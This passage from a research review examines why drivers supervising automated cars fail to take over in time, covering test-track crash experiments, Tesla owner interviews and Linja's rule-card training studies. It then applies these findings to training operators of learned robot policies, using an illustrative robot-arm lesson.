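| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take their hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met a stationary car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

Drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not. Among the 60 with classroom training, they also started steering no earlier, at a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object compared with 1.58 seconds for the others. A hands-on rule is therefore not enough by itself, but it may still help. The groups are small, and by a rough calculation the crash figures are compatible with the rule preventing crashes for 15 in every 100 drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues add that it might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way.

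Comparing the two objects helps show whether drivers saw the hazard too late. Among the 60 with classroom training, drivers first showed surprise about 8.5 seconds before reaching the stationary car and about 6.5 seconds before reaching the smaller bag. The extra two seconds did not lead them to steer significantly earlier, and the crash rates were almost the same. Some drivers may have thought it harmless to run over a bag, but that would not explain the eight who hit the car, which was inflatable.

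Comparing drivers by how much they trusted the car to handle the object provides the clearest support for the expectation account. The table lists the median time before the car reached the object.

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.34 s | 7.57 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if they were off before | 2.40 s | 1.23 s |
| Start of steering | 1.91 s | 1.10 s |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers waited longer to act. At 70 km/h, the low-trust drivers began to steer about 37 metres from the object and the high-trust drivers about 21 metres. Around half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked.

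Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers predict how fast an object ahead should grow in their field of view. A driver in manual control acts when the object grows faster than expected. A driver who expects automatic braking tolerates more growth, because an object also looms larger just before a car brakes for it. If this is right, drivers notice their mistake only after the car fails to brake when they expected it to. The surprise that matters for takeover therefore comes several seconds after the surprise at seeing the object.

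Expectation alone cannot explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking ahead by the end, but a driver who has not been following the road may need longer to understand what an object ahead means.

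Drivers rated their trust after the event, so hitting or avoiding the object may have changed their ratings. A driver who had just swerved around a bag would have had good reason to say the car could not be trusted to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

The crashes show that a driver can be told about a specific limit, meet that exact situation half an hour later, look straight at it and still wait for the car to act. The experiments do not show that instructions have no effect, because all 76 drivers had received them. More drivers might have crashed without instructions.

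### When waiting would have been right

Pipkorn and colleagues recommend designing such systems so that drivers trust them little enough to respond in time but enough to keep using them. The experiment could not show the downside of low trust, because it included no object that the car would have avoided by itself. It measured how often drivers took over when they needed to (the hit rate), but not how often they would take over needlessly (false alarms), so a driver who grabbed the wheel at the sight of any object would have had a perfect record.

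*Do you trust me?*, another Wizard-of-Oz study, describes the opposite case, in which the car itself swerved around hazards that came into view suddenly. After a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most people let it do so without intervening, and they were right to. Until the car swerves or fails to, a driver who is correctly leaving it alone may behave the same way as one who is about to crash. To learn whether people know a system's limits, an experiment would have to mix hazards the car can handle with hazards it can't.

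A car that tells its driver when to take over removes much of this uncertainty. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a separate Wizard-of-Oz experiment in which the car asked drivers to resume control shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them did, and none hit the hazard. Unlike the drivers who had to supervise, they had been free to stop watching the road, yet they drove about as well as they did after driving manually.

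The two experiments differed in other ways, including the length of the automated drive, which was under 15 minutes in the one with takeover requests. The request also came before the hazard was visible, so drivers were already steering when they had to respond. But the contrast fits the idea that supervisors struggle to recognise when the machine will not act. Takeover requests are possible only if the system can detect its own limit early enough. For learned robot policies, the automatic alarms that Römer and colleagues tested missed some failures and interrupted many successful runs.

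### Failures that drivers could anticipate

DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour Before Predictable and Unpredictable Automation Failures*, call an automation failure predictable if a visible cue, such as bad weather or a stopped vehicle, would let a driver anticipate it. A mechanical fault or software error may give no such cue.

Researchers trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, then recorded where the drivers looked from 30 seconds before each failure until they took control. When a failure was predictable, drivers changed how they watched the road, put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner and took over 0.52 seconds sooner. At 70 km/h, a car travels about ten metres in half a second, which could decide whether it stops short of an obstacle.

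This result seems more encouraging than the test-track crashes, but does not show that the training worked. DeGuzman and colleagues had no untrained group, and a stopped vehicle would probably prompt many drivers to act whatever they knew about the car. Testing the training would require exposing trained and untrained drivers to both kinds of failure. If knowledge of the limits helps, trained drivers should take over faster than untrained ones mainly when there is a cue. The presentation also does not describe the driving system, so the result's relevance to learned policies is again an inference.

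The two findings are compatible. The failures involving the garbage bag and the stationary car were also predictable by DeGuzman and colleagues' definition, because drivers could see the objects and had heard about objects in the lane. Most drivers responded in time. An average gain of half a second does not show how many drivers fail to respond at all, and an experiment with 16 drivers could easily include few or none of them.

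DeGuzman and colleagues also conclude that a driver who does not know a system's limits cannot predict failures that should be predictable. Knowing the limits is therefore necessary for anticipating many failures, but the test-track crashes show that it is not sufficient.

### When training contradicts the car

A study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looked separately at what drivers had heard about a car and what it could do (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*). It tested 96 drivers in a modified car with two steering settings. On the better setting, the car stayed in the middle of the lane and took most curves. On the worse one, it wandered from side to side and needed the driver's help on curves.

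Half of the drivers on each setting heard an accurate description of it, and the other half heard the other setting's description. One description said the driver would probably have to intervene while the steering was active, and the other said this might be necessary in rare circumstances.

The steering controller followed lane markings detected by a machine-vision system, and the manufacturer's cruise control managed the speed. Russell and colleagues do not describe this system as a learned policy, so applying their results to learned policies is also an inference.

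Drivers spent about 45 minutes on public roads and then drove repeatedly along a test track at 40 mph. On some runs they texted or watched a video, and on others they had nothing else to do. On the seventh run, without any alert, either a safety driver with hidden controls steered the car across the right-hand lane marking, or the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal another that had slowed to 20 mph.

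Neither the description drivers had heard nor the steering setting significantly affected how long it took to resolve the event. In 13 cases the driver had still not reacted when an experimenter stepped in after six seconds.

This is weak evidence that knowing a car's limits makes no difference, because the surprises barely tested what drivers had been told. The two descriptions differed only about steering, but half of the drivers faced a speed problem. The other half faced a steering problem caused by a hidden person, without the curve or worn lane markings their training had mentioned. In DeGuzman and colleagues' terms, that failure was unpredictable for everyone. By then, drivers had also spent long enough with the car to form their own opinion of its steering.

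The slowed vehicle also complicates the measure. Russell and colleagues counted the event as over once the cruise control had matched the other vehicle's speed, so the time partly reflected what the car did. Several drivers watched without braking because, they said, they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control was able to slow the car, so their expectation was correct on that occasion, but their waiting resembles what the high-trust drivers in the Volvo experiments did before they hit the object.

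Training did affect how people supervised. On public roads and just before the surprise, drivers who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever setting the car had. If 20% of the drivers with the cautious description had their hands off, for example, about 44% of the others would. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from no difference to nine times the odds. On the test track, drivers also looked away from the road more when they had heard the favourable description and the car performed as described.

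Experiencing the surprise changed behaviour more clearly. Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away less, even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. The change was especially marked when there was a video to watch, with the share of time spent looking away from the road falling by 8 percentage points. Drivers' ratings of trust in the steering did not fall significantly, so a questionnaire may miss a change in behaviour that matters for safety.

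### Why Tesla drivers take over

Drivers in experiments spend an hour or two with an unfamiliar car, while owners have months to learn where a system fails and can decide when to switch it off. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Autopilot was meant for highways, and the newer FSD Beta extended automated driving to other roads. Both required constant supervision.

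Drivers said they became complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander or drove without holding the wheel, and some fell asleep. They said FSD Beta kept them alert and stressed, because they had to be ready for unsafe behaviour at any moment. Tesla had warned users that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but the drivers' accounts suggest that its frequent mistakes did as much as the warning to keep them attentive. If so, drivers would pay less attention to a more reliable system.

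The difference may have other causes. On average, drivers had used Autopilot for about 27 months and FSD Beta for only 8, so they had less time to grow relaxed with FSD Beta. City streets also demand more attention than highways.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) draws on the same interviews. One reason drivers gave for switching the system off was that they expected it to perform poorly, for instance in bad weather or on unusual roads. They also switched it off when they trusted their own skills more than the car's. Some did so on roads they didn't know, because they had no experience of how the car would perform there.

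Drivers also took over for reasons that had little to do with predicting a failure, such as enjoying driving, being in a hurry, having an uncomfortable passenger or feeling embarrassed by how the car behaved towards others on the road. Some drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* switched the system off by accident, for example by turning the wheel slightly too hard when they only meant to show that they were holding it. A count of takeovers used to measure foresight would include all of these.

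The interviews are useful as a list of reasons, but they cannot show how common each reason is because the researchers recruited drivers through Tesla forums and similar communities. Of the drivers, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. The interviews also cannot show how often drivers were right when they anticipated a failure, since drivers who took over never found out whether the car would have failed. They do not establish how much of its driving Tesla's software had learned from data, so they cannot safely be treated as direct evidence about learned policies.

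General knowledge of the risk may help little, as a crash involving Raffi Krikorian, the former head of Uber's self-driving car division, shows. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* summarises his essay about it in *The Atlantic*. Krikorian had trained safety drivers in when and how to intervene. His Tesla was driving itself on a residential street that he had driven hundreds of times, and his hands were on the wheel. During a turn, the wheel jerked and the car slowed without warning. He grabbed the wheel but could not recover, and the car hit a concrete wall.

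Krikorian blames his trust in the system, which he says months of smooth driving had conditioned. He may be right, and that would fit the experience of the Volvo drivers. But his description fits equally well with a failure that gave no cue until the wheel moved, which might have left even a suspicious driver too little time to react. He knew that such systems fail, but not that this one would fail in this turn.

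Electrek also relays his example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the safety driver looked up with less than a second left. That driver missed the hazard, whereas the drivers on the Volvo track saw the hazard but misjudged whether they or the car would deal with it. Reminders to watch the road could help drivers who miss a hazard, but they evidently did not correct the Volvo drivers' misjudgment.

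### What might carry over to robot operators

In the test-track experiments, instructors could tell drivers the relevant limit in a few words. Robot operators seldom have this advantage, because nobody can describe most failures of a learned policy so briefly. An operator who has never worked out what a policy's errors have in common cannot recognise when a limit applies, and so fails at an earlier step than the drivers did.

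Acting in time may be easier with a robot than with a car. A slow-moving arm can often stop where it is without harm, while a car at 70 km/h covers almost 20 metres every second. This depends on the task, since stopping does not help once a glass has begun to slip.

Expecting the robot to correct the problem itself may be harder to avoid, because robot policies sometimes do recover from their mistakes. If a robot recovers from 80% of its poor grasps, an operator who takes over at every poor grasp will do so needlessly four times for each failure prevented. Waiting therefore makes sense unless a failure does more harm than four needless takeovers. An operator who understands the robot's abilities accurately could still be wrong to wait, or could wait for good reasons and be surprised.

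Records of robot takeovers do not establish how often operators are surprised. Huang and colleagues collected takeover choices made in response to pictures, and in Korkmaz and Bıyık's block-fitting experiment, an intervention looked much the same whether the operator had expected the error or been startled by it.

An experiment that borrows from the driving studies could separate these possibilities. Operators would learn a specific limit of a learned policy and then supervise it through a long series of successful runs. Some later runs would contain the situation that the policy cannot handle, and others a similar one from which it recovers. Researchers could pause a few runs to ask operators what the robot will do next. In the rest, they could time the first sign of surprise and the first movement of the controls. An operator who predicts that the robot will correct its grasp, notices the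 slip at once and reaches for the controls late has the same problem as the high-trust drivers. That operator needs different help from one who never notices the poor grasp.

The projected motion in Jiang and colleagues' system might help particularly when the operator wrongly expects the robot to correct itself. If the projected path contains no correction, the operator has less reason to wait for one. The projection would help less when the path looks sensible but the grasp fails anyway.

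## Training operators to recognise likely failures

A projected path can prompt an operator while the robot is moving, but training has to work beforehand, by giving the operator an idea of which situations to watch for. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, a dissertation on training people to use AI systems, describes a fault that Tesla owners often reported after the company widened access to FSD Beta in October 2021. On residential streets without painted lanes, the car tended to drive down the middle. Training could prepare a driver for this fault in several ways:

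| Training | What the driver might learn | What the driver must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars | What the car will do, and on which roads |
| List of known failures | The car sometimes hugs the centre of the road | When this happens |
| Described group of errors | On a residential street without lane lines, the car will probably straddle the centre | Whether the street ahead fits the description |
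| Practice with feedback | A video stops as another car approaches, the driver predicts what happens next and then gets the answer with a reason | Whether a new street is similar enough |

The general warning comes from Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, which also lists construction zones and complex intersections as examples. The warning is accurate, but it covers so much driving that it hardly helps anyone decide when to act. More specific instructions may not be enough either, as the crashes on the Volvo test track showed.

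### Failure lists from owners' posts

Developers know the most about a system but have little reason to publicise its faults, so Linja turned to owners. In an earlier project, Linja and others had collected social media posts in which drivers described unexpected behaviour by their cars around the time of the October 2021 release. They split the posts into 273 statements, each about one problem, and two people independently sorted the statements into categories. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.62 at first and 0.92 after they discussed their differences and revised the definitions.

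Both coders put 71 statements under unexpected lane use, 43 under unexpected stopping or slowing, 22 under jerky driving and 20 under timidness, such as hesitating to turn. Only two were about U-turns.

The high agreement shows that the coders understood the posts in the same way, but not that the posts represent the car's failures accurately. Linja calls the drivers' reports impartial because the drivers are not beholden to Tesla, but independent reports can still be unrepresentative. People tend to post when something has annoyed or frightened them, and the collection left out posts that only praised the system. If owners experience 1,000 jerky stops and post about one in 50, but experience only 20 near-collisions and post about all of them, each problem produces 20 posts, although jerky stops are 50 times as common. The counts also depend on how often drivers encounter each situation,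 so two reports about U-turns could mean that the car handles them well or that few drivers tried one.

Owners' posts are therefore useful for discovering kinds of failure but unreliable for estimating how often they happen. The posts can also go out of date within months if the company updates the software.

### Whether forum material helps drivers

Mamun and Mueller (2023), in *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla*, suggest that owners' forums may provide some of the best training available, because the company has an interest in hiding its system's limitations and does not control what owners write. In their two laboratory experiments, drivers trained with information from Tesla FSD forums were better at detecting and predicting hazards in simulated driving scenarios. Mamun, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a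 Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System*, similarly found in two experiments on AI systems more generally that people understood a system better when they could read other users' explanations.

The driving result is encouraging because participants had to apply what they had learned to a scene. But someone who has just read about a car's faults may expect trouble everywhere, and would then detect more hazards and also raise more false alarms. Recognising a hazard in a simulation is also only part of preventing a crash.

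Linja's own Tesla experiment better separated specific knowledge from general suspicion. Linja turned owners' reports into four rules, two about lane position and two about timid driving. A one-page "rule card" explained each rule, illustrated when it did and did not apply, and indicated how likely the behaviour was. The 47 participants were students with driving licences but no experience of self-driving cars. Each studied two of the rules and practised on eight short videos, with feedback after every answer.

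Participants then watched 12 new videos, three for each rule. Each video stopped partway through, and they typed what they thought the car would do next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had been trained on than on the others. General wariness is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have affected their answers on all four rules.

The videos made the task easier than it would be on the road. Where a scene was ambiguous, Linja added text or drew a box or circle to direct participants to the relevant part of the screen, whereas a driver has to notice missing lane lines without help. Participants also predicted the car's next action without having to decide whether to take over. They took the test in the same session as the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

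Linja could not measure how often each behaviour occurred, so the cards used a green, yellow or red traffic light to show a rough estimate that combined how likely a behaviour was with how dangerous it was. This is a weakness, because supervisors need to know the two separately. They might tolerate frequent jerky braking but stay ready to intervene for a rare swerve into oncoming traffic.

Average trust in the car fell by 12% over the session. Some loss of trust is reasonable after learning about faults, but the participants had also been asked about two rules they had never studied. In interviews, some said these gaps in their knowledge had surprised them.

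### Comparing rules, examples and practice

Before the Tesla study, Linja compared different parts of the training in four experiments with a total of 200 participants. Participants saw a handwritten digit and predicted whether a simple classifier would read it correctly. Most people can recognise a handwritten digit, so this was a direct test of failure prediction. The classifier misread half of the digits in the tests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

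Each participant worked through four pairs of easily confused digits, such as zeros and sixes, with different training for each pair. In the fourth experiment, for example, every participant studied cards with rules about how the classifier read digits for one pair, practised predicting its answers for another, did both for a third and had no training for the last. One rule was that the classifier often read a zero as a six if the writer had not closed the circle. In the first three experiments, for at least one pair, participants saw only examples of digits that the classifier had read correctly and incorrectly, and had to find the patterns themselves.

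| Training | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct and incorrect examples | 55–56% | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

Scores are comparable only within an experiment, because Linja chose clearer test digits and improved the instructions as the work went on. Even untrained participants scored higher in the later experiments.

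Examples helped, but less than the other methods. In the fourth experiment, every kind of training improved predictions significantly. Participants did better on digits where they had both the card and practice than on digits where they had only the card. Results with practice alone did not differ significantly from either.

Linja's feedback named the rule that applied and explained why, so practice alone also taught the rules. Players in the assembly-line game, by contrast, had to infer the rule from their wins and losses. The digit experiments support explaining a pattern and having people apply it, but they do not show how well people would learn from practice without the explanation.

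The 90% scores also depended on carefully chosen digits. Linja replaced test items that didn't fit the rules and, from the third experiment on, used only items to which a single rule applied. To estimate how reliable the open-zero rule was, Linja had examined 100 closed zeros and 100 open ones. The classifier read 60 of the closed zeros correctly and misread 78 of the open ones as sixes. Someone who followed that rule perfectly on those 200 digits would be right

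(60 + 78) / 200 = 69%

of the time. A second rule might improve on this, but many ordinary digits would fit neither rule clearly.

Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use, where the classifier was right 89.2% of the time. If trained people still judged 91% of both its errors and its correct readings accurately, then in 1,000 digits they would catch about 98 of the 108 errors and raise 80 false alarms, so just over half of their alarms would be real. At the untrained score of 74%, they would catch about 80 errors and raise 232 false alarms, so only about a quarter would be real. Training would still be valuable, but mostly because it reduced false alarms.

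### Describing the errors beside each case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a simpler form of instruction in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They gave people behaviour descriptions, which are statements of how well an AI performed on a particular group of cases, for example that it was 20% accurate for "this type of instance".

The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers and one saw both the answers and the descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers prepared the AI's answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of five in one difficult set and one of five in another. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall, although the true figure was 73%.

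On the reviews and birds, people with the AI were significantly more accurate than people working alone only when they also had the descriptions. However, the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI alone on any of the three tasks, which weakens the evidence that the descriptions themselves made the difference.

The review results show how hard it can be to use such information. The AI did badly on very short reviews and on those with more than three exclamation marks. Since there were only two possible answers, people could have followed the AI on ordinary reviews and chosen the opposite answer whenever a description appeared. They would have been right on

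19 + 3 + 4 = 26

of the 30 reviews, or 87%. Instead, the average stayed below the 73% they would have scored by always following the AI. The descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. Participants did better than people working alone mainly on the ordinary reviews, where they could benefit from the AI's accurate answers. People working alone were right only 56% of the time, so they had little ability to correct the AI by reading a review more carefully.

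People were already about 90% accurate on satellite images without help, so they had little to gain from a description of the AI's errors. The descriptions helped most when people had to distinguish two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell these birds apart on their own, but became less accurate when they saw the AI's answers, which were often wrong. Adding the descriptions prevented this drop in accuracy. The descriptions did not significantly help people distinguish two species of wren.

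A description is therefore most useful when people would otherwise accept a mistake they can correct. For a robot, this might be a bad grasp that looks acceptable to an untrained operator but is easy to fix by hand. Knowing where the robot fails will help less if the operator can already see the problem or cannot perform the grasp any better.

Cabrera and colleagues displayed each description beside the cases it applied to, so participants did not have to remember it or recognise a difficult case for themselves. The descriptions therefore worked more as warnings than as training. But people may still need practice in using them. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy among people who saw descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points over the session.

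### Choosing which failures to teach

An operator can remember only a few rules, so someone must choose them. For the digit experiments, Linja used a simple procedure:

1. Compare misread digits with correctly read ones and list visible differences, such as an open circle. This gave about 20 patterns across four pairs of digits.
2. For each pattern, find 100 digits that have it and 100 that don't.
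3. Count how often the classifier misreads the digits in each group.
4. For each pair of digits, teach the two patterns with the highest rates.

This finds reliable rules but can favour rare ones. Here are invented results for a robot arm that drops 100 objects in 1,000 attempts:

| Situation | Attempts | Drops | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, transparent object | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Any transparent object | 100 | 50 | 50% |
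| Object near the table edge | 60 | 24 | 40% |

If the teacher chose the two groups with the highest drop rates, the lessons would be on wet transparent objects and on transparent objects in general. Together they would cover only 50 drops, because the second group includes the first. For this robot, it would be better to start with the lesson that covers the most drops, then choose the one that covers the most of the remaining drops. If 20 of the drops near the table edge involved opaque objects, lessons on transparent objects and the table edge would together cover 70 drops. The teacher could also give more weight to harmful drops and subtract a penalty for each needless intervention.

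Both methods require someone to have noticed the pattern first. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a technique by Mozannar and colleagues could cover failures that developers have not yet described. It looks for groups of similar cases around a model's failures and teaches people with examples from those groups. But learners might have to work out what the examples have in common, which people found difficult with the baseball photographs.

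### A lesson for a robot that drops transparent objects

The following lesson is an untested illustration based on these findings. It uses the invented robot arm above, which drops 50 of 100 transparent objects and 50 of 900 others.

The operator begins with a rule card: "If the object is transparent, the arm may grip it too close to the rim. It drops about half of these objects. It does not loosen its grip and try again." Without the last sentence, operators might see the bad grip and wait for the robot to correct it. The card also gives the software version and the number of attempts the estimate is based on.

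The operator next watches a video of a failure, in which the gripper closes near the rim of a clear glass, lifts it and loses its grip. The video pauses at the last moment when the operator could still have stopped the arm safely, so that the operator learns when to act as well as what to expect.

The operator then sees a near-miss success, in which the arm safely lifts a glass of the same shape with a paper sleeve around it. Because only the sleeve has changed, it is easier to see where the rule stops applying. Another video shows the arm successfully lifting a clear glass, to make clear that the rule predicts a higher risk of failure, not certain failure. The errors in this training are the robot's own, unlike the wrong paths in Narayan's grid-world lessons.

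After practising with feedback that includes explanations, the operator takes a test with 20 new videos that stop just before the gripper closes. Ten show transparent objects, five of which the arm will drop, and ten show opaque objects, one of which it will drop. The operator predicts each outcome and says whether the robot would correct a poor grip.

| | Always predicts success | Follows the rule |
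|---|---|---|
| Drops predicted | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| False alarms | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Predictions that are right | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy alone would make the lesson look useless, because following the rule catches five of the six drops but also raises five false alarms. The rule is still worth following if a broken glass does more harm than one needless intervention. A second test several days later, without the card, would show whether the operator still remembers the rule. The operator should also supervise the real arm through a long series of successes before a transparent object appears, because answering a question about a paused video is easier than acting after an uneventful hour.

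Suppose the developers then update the arm. It now drops only five of 100 transparent objects but 30 of 100 polished metal ones, which it used to handle well. An operator who follows the old rule would intervene needlessly with 95 transparent objects and fail to intervene before any of the 30 metal drops, much like the player with outdated knowledge in the assembly-line game.

The operator should therefore take a new prediction test before any new instruction, using videos of the updated arm handling glass, metal and other objects. This test shows whether the operator still relies on the old rule. The operator then studies a revised card and takes another test with different videos. Linja suggests that experienced users need lessons about unusual failures and changes to the system more than the basics. In this case, the revised card should explain that transparent objects are now fairly safe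 and warn about metal ones.
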